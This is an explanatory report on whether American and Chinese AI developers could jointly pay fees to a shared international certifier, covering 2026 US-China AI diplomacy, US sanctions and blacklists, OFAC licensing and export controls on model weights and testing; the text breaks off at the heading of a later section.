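# Whether US and Chinese AI firms could jointly pay a shared international certifier

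## The proposed certifier and the state of US–China relations on AI

An international AI certifier would test or audit an AI company, or one of its models, against a published standard and then issue or refuse a certificate. It would mainly assess frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Nobody has set one up, but several proposals for governing advanced AI include something like it. Charging the developers is one way to pay for it.

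The most powerful models come from the United States and China, as Lim and Kok note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), so a certifier funded by fees would collect money from companies in both countries. That would be awkward while Washington restricts the chips that Chinese companies may buy and accuses several of them of stealing the output of American models.

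### What the certifier would do, and what it would cost

A developer with a new model nearly ready for release would send the certifier its own test results and an account of how it protects the model from theft. The certifier's staff would then run their own tests, for instance on whether the model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The developer would get its certificate if the results met the standard, and otherwise would have to add safeguards and try again.

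*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a fuller set of checks that governments could impose at home and later harmonise. Developers would submit a risk assessment before a large training run, the biggest data centres would send usage reports to auditors, and independent testers would examine the finished model before release. The testers would need controlled access to the model and perhaps to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This access is the most sensitive part of the work because anyone who copies the weights has the model, and it is more sensitive still when the tester answers to nobody in the developer's own country.

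A developer has little reason to open its models to outsiders, let alone pay for certification, unless someone acts on the certificate. For example, a regulator might require one before a model is released, or a chip supplier might require one before shipping chips.

One argument for charging developers is that their models create the work, so income from fees would grow with the amount of testing. Developers can also afford it. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, and put the number of companies that international rules would need to cover at five to ten. Fees also need no vote in any parliament, which matters if the certifier is to start before governments have agreed on much. But an old worry about auditors applies here too. A body that depends on its customers' money has a reason not to fail them, especially when it has so few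 customers.

A fee here means money that a company pays the certifier for certification or as a condition of being certified. International bodies more often get money from governments, in two ways. Member states must pay assessed contributions under an agreed scale, while voluntary contributions carry no obligation and are sometimes given for a purpose the giver chooses. A certifier could receive the same $30 million from China by any of these routes. Chinese developers could pay for tests. The Chinese government could owe the sum as a member, and fall into arrears if it did not pay. Or it could donate the money, perhaps for a testing laboratory it wanted built, and give nothing the next year. The route would affect which law applies and who could stop the money.

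The sections that follow use a hypothetical organisation, the example certifier, for their calculations. It is based in a third country and accepts applications from American and Chinese developers. It spends $100 million a year, of which American firms pay $60 million in fees, Chinese firms $30 million and firms from elsewhere $10 million. The figures are not taken from any real organisation or published budget.

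Split among Belfield's five to ten companies, $100 million would average $10 million to $20 million each. That is 1 to 2 per cent of what a company spends on a $1 billion training run, so developers could afford it without much difficulty. The certifier would be at risk, since losing one average customer would cut its income by a tenth to a fifth. It would have $70 million left if all the Chinese firms stopped paying, and $40 million if all the American firms did.

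### What existing proposals say about China and about money

Calls for an international AI agency go back to mid-2023, when the UN Secretary-General, the Pope and several companies and academics backed the idea of an "IAEA for AI". The model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safeguards for nuclear facilities and inspects them. Belfield acknowledges that these early calls lacked a substantive plan and proposes one.

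The proposed International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether developers follow them, and promote research and shared access to the technology. It would grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) would first evaluate the next generation of models, then build a network for sharing data and methods. Governments would then turn the shared practices into common standards at the regular international AI summits. Monitoring would follow, starting with light checks such as whether a company has published the safety policy it promised. Audits and inspections of data centres would come last, and Belfield treats full on-site inspection as a distant aspiration.

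Belfield sees a good reason for China to be a member. If every country that develops frontier AI belongs to the same forum, none can gain by undercutting the others on safety. But Belfield gives more weight to the general antagonism between the two powers, Chinese objections to the American-led controls on chip exports, and American and allied fears of Chinese espionage. Belfield therefore considers an agency of US allies "without China" more likely. A companion treaty would then allow exports of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant.

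Belfield does foresee agreements with adversaries, but in a different part of the scheme. They are the fifth and last phase of a proposed partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. The agency has no such phase, so Chinese developers would remain outside the certifying body for a long time and the question of their fees would not arise. The example certifier instead admits both sides from the start.

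Washington and Beijing have set up an official channel on AI since Belfield wrote in September 2024. Belfield's scheme relies on states wanting American-controlled chips badly enough to accept inspection, and that inducement now looks weaker for China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may buy under licence, because Chinese firms are trying to build their own. Bessent thought those firms were probably many years behind. Weak demand for a second-tier chip does not prove weak demand for the best ones, but it suggests that chip access alone may not persuade Chinese developers to accept certification, and that something else, such as entry to foreign markets, would have to make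 the fee worth paying.

Belfield specifies the agency's tasks and phases but does not say whether companies or member states would pay for it. The closest thing to a budget in the discussion is a proposal from France's national AI commission, which recommended a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing infrastructure in poorer countries. The commission also proposed a World AI Organization to define binding standards and how they would be audited. In Belfield's account, the proposed money would go toward wider access to AI, with no separate funding for auditing.

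Belfield's agency would monitor firms and their facilities, whereas under a rival proposal an international body would certify whole jurisdictions. This difference hints that firms might pay for Belfield's agency, since it could bill the firms it inspects, while a body that certifies countries would more naturally be funded by governments.

The plan also faces an objection that applies to any certifier shared between rivals. Governments agreed on the danger of nuclear material when they founded the IAEA, but they have no such agreement about AI. Belfield replies that testing will supply the missing evidence. That may be right over several years, but a certifier needs a published standard before it can refuse anyone a certificate, so some agreement on what counts as dangerous has to come before most of the evidence.

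### The diplomacy of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI took up more of the agenda each time. At the Beijing summit in May, the two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, writes that they talked about guardrails and signed nothing.

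On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries. After Xi visited Washington a few days later, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The dialogue was to meet again by November, and the two countries would report serious incidents to each other through a bilateral channel. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents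 would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump took the opposite position in public that week. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, then posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". The heads of two American developers asked governments to do more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the UN Security Council to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to build ways for governments to verify each other's promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Neither offered to fund a common inspector, but their requests suggest that some of the largest potential fee-payers would not oppose one on principle. China had already launched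 a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

Before the third summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two governments would go on to share methods for testing AI models through their dialogue, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November. Of everything they discussed in 2026, sharing these methods comes closest to a certifier's work. Five days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

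Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and accounts differ on what they agreed about AI. Bessent named one result, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major operation should begin without them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how this would work. Trump, however, told reporters that he and Xi had also agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, reported his statement to Chinese readers in *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).

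The Chinese version is less substantial. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The longer Chinese-language readout, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), reports that Trump favoured closer cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence. Both readouts record a decision to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but no agreement on joint AI rules. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected global regulation altogether. Until a text appears, the joint rules are best treated as one president's description of a conversation.

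The two governments have a dialogue, an agreed channel for incidents, an intention to compare testing methods and an understanding about military decisions, but none of these creates a joint certifier. They have announced no common standard and no staffed or funded body that could examine a model from either country. Companies are also largely absent. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, saw the lack of private-sector involvement as a key gap in the September proposal.

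Negotiators got the dialogue started by keeping the chip dispute out of it, and the leaders still talked about AI safety three days after new chip restrictions, which can be read as a hopeful sign. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system does not require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. A certifier would require more than that, because its staff would have to look inside the models, whereas an alert system lets each government decide what to disclose and when. Several of the most likely Chinese customers also face US accusations. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

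Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce between their countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). A certifier would have to collect its fees every year, whether or not the truce is extended.

The question of whether American and Chinese developers could jointly pay the example certifier has four parts, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

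- Is the payment lawful? Sanctions, the rules that forbid or restrict dealings with named persons, companies or countries, can block a transfer of money even when nobody objects to its purpose.
- Is the testing lawful? A developer might be free to pay the invoice and still need its government's permission to show the certifier's foreign staff what they have to see. Export controls, which govern the movement of certain goods, software and technical information to foreign countries or persons, apply to the testing and not to the bank transfer.
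- Will governments let it continue? The home government, meaning that of the country where a developer is based, could permit the fee this year and forbid it the next, or lean on its companies without changing any law.
- Will other states accept it? A regulator in Brussels or New Delhi might refuse to rely on a certificate that the tested companies had paid for, or insist that governments fund the certifier and share in running it.

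## Checking whether US sanctions and blacklists stop a payment

A Chinese company does not normally need American permission to pay an organisation in a third country. The payment becomes a problem under US law if a rule applies to the payer, an owner of the payer, the bank that transfers the money, or an employee who accepts it.

Suppose the example certifier's $30 million from China comes from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which each pay a $10 million fee. All three train advanced models, but the US government has treated each differently. Zhipu is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of parties that may not receive controlled items without a licence. Alibaba is on the 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of what it considers Chinese military companies. DeepSeek was on neither list as of the latest report.

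The certifier, or a bank acting for it, would check each fee in this order:

1. Get the exact legal name of the company sending the money, which may be a subsidiary, and trace its owners.
2. Look for the payer and its owners on each US list. If a name matches, read what that list forbids, since most of the lists restrict something other than paying a fee.
3. Follow the money from bank to bank. Dollars usually pass through a bank in the United States even when the payer and the recipient are both abroad.
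4. Examine the certifier itself, including where it has its seat, who owns it and which of its staff are American.

The lists change, so the certifier has to repeat the search before every payment.

### What each list does to money

The Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) List is the list that stops payments. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds names to it under many sanctions programmes, each with its own regulations. The cyber programme is the closest fit for an AI developer accused of taking American technology. Its rules, which the Treasury reissued in full in the Federal Register (2022), block a listed person's property if it is in the United States or held by a US person. Nobody may transfer or pay out blocked property without a licence.

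The rules also prohibit "any contribution or provision of funds, goods, or services" to a listed person or for that person's benefit, and receiving any of these from one. This covers both paying a listed certifier and receiving its services. Calling the fee a donation would not avoid the prohibition, since a separate provision covers charitable contributions.

The Treasury keeps another list with a confusingly similar name, the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. US persons generally may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026). A certification fee buys a service, so this list would matter only if the certifier acquired a listed company's securities, for example by accepting shares as payment or investing its reserves in a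 listed developer.

Commerce's Entity List is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce list foreign persons considered a threat and restrict "exports, reexports, and in-country transfers of any controlled items" to them. This summary of the law comes from *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls. The restrictions apply to items sent to a listed company, whereas a fee is money coming from it. They could still apply to test software or technical findings that the certifier sends back to the company.

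The 1260H list is named after a section of the 2021 defence authorisation act. Morrison Foerster write that being on it "does not, by itself, impose sanctions or prohibit commercial transactions". Since 30 June 2026, though, the Pentagon has not been allowed to buy directly from a listed company. It also may not contract with a firm that employs a lobbyist who works for a listed company. The Wire China (2026) reports that from July 2027 the Pentagon will refuse suppliers that use listed companies' components.

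| List | Kept by | What it restricts | Does it stop a listed developer's fee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List | Treasury | Almost all dealings with US persons, including payments in either direction | Yes, if a US person, a US bank or property in the United States is involved |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | US persons' trading in the company's public securities | No |
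| Entity List | Commerce | Shipments and transfers of controlled goods, software and technology to the company | No |
| 1260H list | Pentagon | The Pentagon's purchases from the company, and its contracts with firms that share the company's lobbyists | No |

Most US listings of Chinese AI firms therefore do not forbid a fee to a third party, as long as "most listings" means the Entity List and the 1260H list, where the best-known firms are. This applies only to the fee. An American developer with defence contracts could pay the same certifier as Alibaba, because it would be buying from the certifier, not from Alibaba. But a certifier that rented Alibaba's cloud computers and also sold testing to the Pentagon could fall under the procurement ban.

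### Owners who do not appear on any list

Checking a payer against the SDN List requires checking its owners as well as its name. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not listed. OFAC's *Addition of General Licenses for the Official Business of the United States* (2022) added this interpretation to the regulations of several older programmes, and the cyber rules also contain it.

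The stakes of different blocked owners are added together. If one blocked company owns 30 per cent of a payer and another owns 20 per cent, the payer is blocked. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a blocked company owns 50 per cent of a holding company, which owns 50 per cent of the payer, the holding company is blocked, and so is the payer, even though the first company's indirect stake in the payer is only 25 per cent. At 49 per cent the rule does not apply, but the Treasury can still list a company that it decides a blocked person controls.

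The same arithmetic applies to the certifier if its customers own it. If developers held shares in proportion to their fees, the three Chinese firms would together own 30 per cent, and the rule would not block the certifier even if the Treasury blocked all three. An even split between American and Chinese owners, though it looks fairer, would mean that blocking all the Chinese owners also blocked the certifier. A certifier with no shareholders avoids the problem, because the rule is based on ownership, not on who supplies the income.

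Commerce has tried to introduce a similar rule for exports. In September 2025 it extended its controls to affiliates of companies on the Entity List and certain other lists. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) calls this the "50% Affiliates Rule", after the ownership share that triggers it. Commerce suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and just before the year ended it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the trade truce is also due to end.

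While the affiliates rule is suspended, it does not extend a parent's restrictions to a subsidiary that is not itself on the Entity List. If the suspension ends in January, an exporter might need a licence to send the subsidiary controlled software or technology, but the subsidiary could still pay its fee.

### Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek

Commerce put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu can still pay its $10 million, even in dollars, because the listing restricts only what others send to it. It would gain nothing by paying through an unlisted subsidiary. Zhipu can ask Commerce to remove it from the list, but it doesn't need to be removed to pay the fee.

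The Pentagon listed Alibaba more recently, on 8 June 2026, together with Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The list had by then grown to 188 entities. The Pentagon said Alibaba contributes to China's defence industry because of its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding* (2026). The newspaper adds that a listed company can still do business in the United States.

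Alibaba sued within weeks, calling the designation baseless and saying it was losing backers in the United States (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). On 26 October, a federal judge in San Jose ordered the government to stop enforcing the ban on Pentagon contracts with companies that lobby for Alibaba (Bloomberg, 2026, *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting*). The order did not take Alibaba off the list, and it does not clearly protect a lobbyist for Baidu, since it concerns work for Alibaba.

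None of this stops Alibaba from paying the certifier. The lobbying ban isn't a problem for the certifier as long as it speaks to US officials only on its own behalf. If it argued a listed client's case to them, it might be treated as that client's lobbyist, and American developers with Pentagon contracts would then have a reason not to hire it.

DeepSeek has come close to being put on both the Entity List and the Pentagon's 1260H list. In June 2026, Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List the year before, but Commerce had not published the listings. US lawmakers had also asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to the 1260H list, but The Wire China found that it was not on the final version. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*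 (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October, Commerce had still not put any Chinese company that publishes its models' weights on the Entity List over the alleged copying of American models.

A listing that Commerce has approved but not published restricts nobody, so neither list affects DeepSeek's fee. If Commerce published the listing, DeepSeek, like Zhipu, could still pay, but an American company would need a licence to send it controlled software or technology. Commerce would probably refuse that licence, according to Reuters.

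On this record, the whole $30 million could lawfully reach the certifier.

### If the Treasury blocked DeepSeek

Chinese AI developers could realistically be added to the SDN List. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions against them in July 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported. DeepSeek was among the firms that US agencies accused in September.

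The cyber programme could provide a legal basis for blocking DeepSeek. Under the rules in the Federal Register, the Treasury may block a company that knowingly profits from trade secrets taken through computers, if the theft is likely to pose a significant threat to US national security or the economy. Misappropriation includes obtaining something without consent or under false pretences, which could cover opening accounts under false names to copy a model's answers. It is less clear that answers a company sells to the public are trade secrets. If blocked, DeepSeek could ask the Treasury to reconsider, but the money would stay frozen in the meantime.

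An American developer could keep paying its own fee, because the certifier would not itself be blocked. It could no longer sign a joint funding agreement with DeepSeek, because US persons may not enter into contracts that a blocked person has signed. An agreement signed before the listing would not protect it, because the prohibitions override existing contracts. The American developer would also have to make sure that none of its money subsidised DeepSeek's tests, since that would count as providing funds for a blocked person's benefit. These restrictions are a good reason to give each developer a separate contract and charge it for its own tests, even while no developer is blocked.

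If DeepSeek sent $10 million from China to the certifier's account in Geneva through a US bank in New York, the bank would have to freeze the money. It could not forward the money or send it back, and would have to hold it in a blocked, interest-bearing account until OFAC licensed its release. The rule also covers US banks' branches abroad and foreign banks' branches in the United States, but not a Chinese bank's offices in China.

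The certifier's American staff would face the widest restrictions. These would apply to US persons, meaning US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. An American evaluator in Geneva could not test DeepSeek's model for certification, and an American finance director could not approve the invoice. Colleagues of other nationalities might carry on without them, but that would be hard in a small organisation that shares managers, computers and bank accounts. An American cloud provider could not knowingly host the tests either. It is unclear whether an American could independently study DeepSeek's openly published weights, because the rules count copyrights as property.

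Sanctions would also complicate refunds. If DeepSeek had paid for a year and the Treasury blocked the company after six months, the certifier might owe DeepSeek a $5 million refund. Without a licence, an American employee could not send the refund or deduct from it anything DeepSeek owed.

If the certifier were based outside the United States, employed no Americans on DeepSeek's tests, and took DeepSeek's fee in renminbi through Chinese banks, the direct prohibitions would hardly apply. But the Treasury may also block anyone it finds to have "materially assisted" a blocked person or provided services in support of one. If it blocked the certifier, American developers would have to stop paying. The certifier would be risking $60 million a year to keep $10 million, so it would almost certainly drop DeepSeek unless OFAC gave it a licence.

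### Licences for international organisations

OFAC can issue a licence for a transaction that its rules would otherwise forbid. A specific licence goes to one applicant, while a general licence covers a whole class of transactions and needs no application. In December 2022, OFAC issued or amended general licences across many sanctions programmes, including one for the official business of certain international organisations (OFAC, 2022).

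The licence for international organisations covers only those it names, so a new certifier would not qualify merely because it was international and served the public. In the cyber programme, the licence covers the United Nations and its agencies, two World Bank bodies that deal with investment disputes and investment insurance, four groups of development banks, and the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *31 CFR Part 578* still contains this licence, along with one that supports non-governmental organisations' activities. But OFAC created the NGO licences mainly for humanitarian work, and testing commercial AI models would be hard to present as humanitarian.

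The certifier could become part of the UN system. *The U.S. Department of the Treasury Implements Historic Humanitarian Sanctions Exceptions*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, notes that the US licence covers the UN's "Specialized Agencies and Related Organizations" and that OFAC has published guidance on which bodies count. A cooperation agreement with a UN agency might not be enough to qualify. Joining the UN system would require a long negotiation among governments, which charging fees was supposed to avoid.

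OFAC could instead add the certifier by name to the lists of organisations its licences cover. These lists already differ between sanctions programmes, and OFAC attributes the differences to foreign policy. The North Korea licence includes Gavi, which finances vaccines. The Burma licence includes the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which sets a disclosure standard for oil, gas and mining. OFAC has therefore exempted a standard-setting body outside the UN before, although that licence deals with sanctions on Burma and not with a dispute over American technology. The certifier would need to be listed under each programme that might apply, because a licence under one does not count under another.

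The licence for a named organisation's "official business" covers only transactions by its employees, grantees and contractors, and a developer paying for a certificate is none of these. OFAC might accept that collecting the fee is part of the organisation's official business, but the certifier would want that in writing. The licence also does not release money from a blocked account unless it explicitly authorises that. Under some sanctions programmes, it excludes most transfers to blocked persons, which would rule out a refund to a blocked developer. OFAC can also exclude a particular company from any licence. An OFAC licence does not replace one that Commerce requires.

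The safest course would be to get a specific licence that names the developer, the fee, the testing and the bank. But the licence would have to come from the Treasury, which had just blocked the developer. American officials might grant one if they wanted outsiders to test the model, and refuse if the sanctions were meant to isolate the company.

### Why a bank may refuse a lawful payment

A bank can refuse a payment that no rule forbids. It earns little from a single transfer and could lose a lot if it has misread the payer's ownership or missed a new addition to a sanctions list or blacklist. In 2022, the maximum civil penalty was $311,562 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and the fixed amount has since risen with inflation. The maximum for a $10 million fee would therefore be $20 million. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, but civil penalties do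 not, so a bank cannot count on being excused for an honest mistake.

OFAC evidently expects banks to stop some payments even when it has licensed them. In its cyber rules, it advises anyone sending a licensed payment through the US financial system to cite the licence, "to avoid the blocking or rejection of the transfer". According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, OFAC has also issued guidance on the checks that banks should make before processing licensed transfers. Those checks take staff time even when they turn up nothing.

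Zhipu and Alibaba would attract this caution, although neither company's listing bars it from paying. A bank may treat the 1260H list as a warning. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told The Wire China that the list signals which Chinese companies might face further restrictions. Morrison Foerster also sees a higher risk that the Treasury will add companies on it to its securities list. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party has said that no American company should do business with companies on the 1260H list. A bank with many American customers has to take such pressure into account, even if the law permits the payment.

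Alibaba's experience shows how quickly business partners can leave. *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026) reports that the company dropped dozens of lobbyists after the Pentagon listed it, and Bloomberg reports that Washington's most powerful lobbying firms rushed to cut ties with it and other Chinese technology companies. This is only indirect evidence about banks, because the lobbying firms had a legal reason to leave. If they had stayed, their other clients could have lost Pentagon contracts, and no equivalent rule penalises a bank for carrying Alibaba's fee. The court order in Alibaba's favour came more than four months after the listing. A certifier that lost its bank for that long could miss a whole round of Chinese fees, even if a court later found that it had done nothing wrong.

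## Checking whether US export controls stop the testing a fee buys

The testing is harder to clear legally than the payment because the certifier's staff may have to handle a model's weights, read about how the developer protects them, and explain to the developer why its model failed. US export controls can apply to all of these activities, even when nobody ships anything or leaves the country.

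The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover information as well as goods and software. The legal term for this information is "technology". The underlying statute defines it as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, a program or other technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). People can share it in a document or in conversation.

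The certifier would need to answer these questions about everything its staff will see or carry:

1. Do the US regulations apply to it? They apply to things located in the United States, to American-made things anywhere, and to some foreign products with American content. They do not apply to published information or software, meaning anything the public can obtain and freely pass on.
2. How does Commerce classify it? Sensitive items have a numbered entry on the Commerce Control List, and the entry determines which countries require a licence. Everything else under the regulations belongs to a residual category called EAR99, which most foreign recipients can have without a licence.
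3. Who will receive it, and what will they use it for? A company on the Entity List generally needs a licence even for EAR99 items. Separate restrictions apply to military-intelligence users in China and several other countries.
4. Which country does it go to? If the recipient is a person, this can depend on nationality and not on where the person is standing.
5. Do the answers add up to a licence requirement? If so, whoever is sending the item must get the licence before sending it.

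Cyber Security News lists four legal routes by which a model can reach a foreign country or a foreigner: taking it out of the United States (an export), moving it between two foreign countries (a reexport), handing it over within one foreign country (a transfer), and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States.

A deemed export is any "release in the United States of 'technology' or source code to a foreign person", according to the provision quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco explains controlled technology to a visitor from Beijing, the engineer has exported it to China. A Chinese citizen with a US green card is not a foreign person under this rule, and a former Chinese citizen who is now Swiss counts as Swiss.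 A similar rule applies abroad, so a certifier in Geneva would also have to monitor what technology its Swiss staff share with their Chinese colleagues.

Commerce explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to technology that the visitor never sees. For software, the rule on deemed exports covers only the source code that programmers write and read, not the compiled version that a computer runs.

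### How the rules treat model weights

The US Commerce Department first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the entry excluded open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. An American developer would have needed authorisation to send the weights of its best closed model to the certifier.

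Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect, although nobody was applying it. Commerce formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026 through a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule mainly concerns chips, but it also deletes entry 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

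Model weights therefore no longer have their own entry. If they are technology and no other entry describes them, they are EAR99, and an American developer could normally send them to Geneva without a licence. Whether they are technology is uncertain, because someone would have to identify the controlled item that they are necessary for. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights probably releases technology.

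The more practical worry is that Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. It did so for 18 days in June 2026 with two Anthropic models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could also place the most capable models in a holding category it keeps for items not yet on the main list. A sensible developer would ask Commerce before handing weights to a foreign body, even though no export-control entry currently requires it to.

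Testing a model by sending it prompts is less likely to breach export controls, because the tester sees the model's answers but not its weights. Commerce has long held that a foreigner who uses software on a US server has not received an export if they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley describes this position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and Mayer Brown traces it to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

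That position may not last. In its letter to Anthropic, Commerce treated ordinary access to a model as an export. It later withdrew the letter, but that did not settle whether it had the power to treat access this way. Commerce could argue that access allows distillation, in which a company asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Remote Access Security Act would authorise Commerce to require licences for remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, and it was still pending in June. The bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through the cloud, but it could also change how Commerce treats remote access to AI models, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

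### How a blacklisting disrupted standards work

The US Commerce Department has already had to decide what Americans may share with blacklisted Chinese companies when both take part in the same technical body. On 16 May 2019, it put the telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. Huawei also took part in the groups that write standards for 5G mobile networks, where engineers from competing companies explain technical proposals to each other. After the listing, an American engineer who explained a proposal with a Huawei engineer in the room might have been exporting technology to a listed company.

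Commerce responded within a week by issuing a temporary licence that covered work on 5G standards. In August 2019 it removed that part of the licence, reasoning that existing provisions were enough, and published an advisory opinion on what companies could release to Huawei. It later rescinded the opinion and removed it from its website. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) recounts these changes. They probably did little to reassure companies deciding whether to send engineers to meetings.

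*Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, a rule issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in July 2024, reports that many US companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies and in legitimate standards work. It also reports that standards bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. Much of this account rests on comments from companies and industry groups that wanted looser rules, so it may overstate the damage. But Commerce accepted the complaint, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm done by its own controls.

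The first permanent fix, in June 2020, let Americans release certain low-level technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates for work on a standard in a recognised standards organisation. Commerce received 22 relevant comments, all generally supportive, but most warned that the uncertainty remained because the exemption covered only Huawei. Participants in standards work often do not disclose which company they represent, so an American could not easily tell whether another listed company was present.

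In September 2022, Commerce extended the exemption to every company on the Entity List and to some software. It also began defining the qualifying activity instead of the qualifying organisations. A "standards-related activity" was "the development, adoption or application of any standard", with the intent that the resulting standard would be "published". The definition included interpreting and implementing a standard as well as writing one.

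The 2022 exemption removed only the licence requirement that came from being on the Entity List. An American might still need a licence under a separate rule, such as one on military users. This problem was growing, because Commerce had added more than 400 organisations to the list under other provisions since June 2020. One organisation expected its legal department to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

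The July 2024 rule went further and took qualifying releases outside the export regulations, whoever received them. It also covered work on standards that had already been published, and it dropped the condition that compliance be voluntary. The Commerce Department pointed to the UN's civil aviation organisation, where the American and Russian aviation authorities both help to set safety standards. Commerce did not want to leave that work to others just because some members faced US export controls.

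The episode is encouraging for a shared certifier because it shows that Commerce will loosen its controls when they push Americans out of a body that matters to US industry. But the 2024 rule came more than five years after the Huawei listing. A certifier that lost its American inspectors for even one year would struggle to justify its fees.

### Whether certifying an unpublished model would qualify

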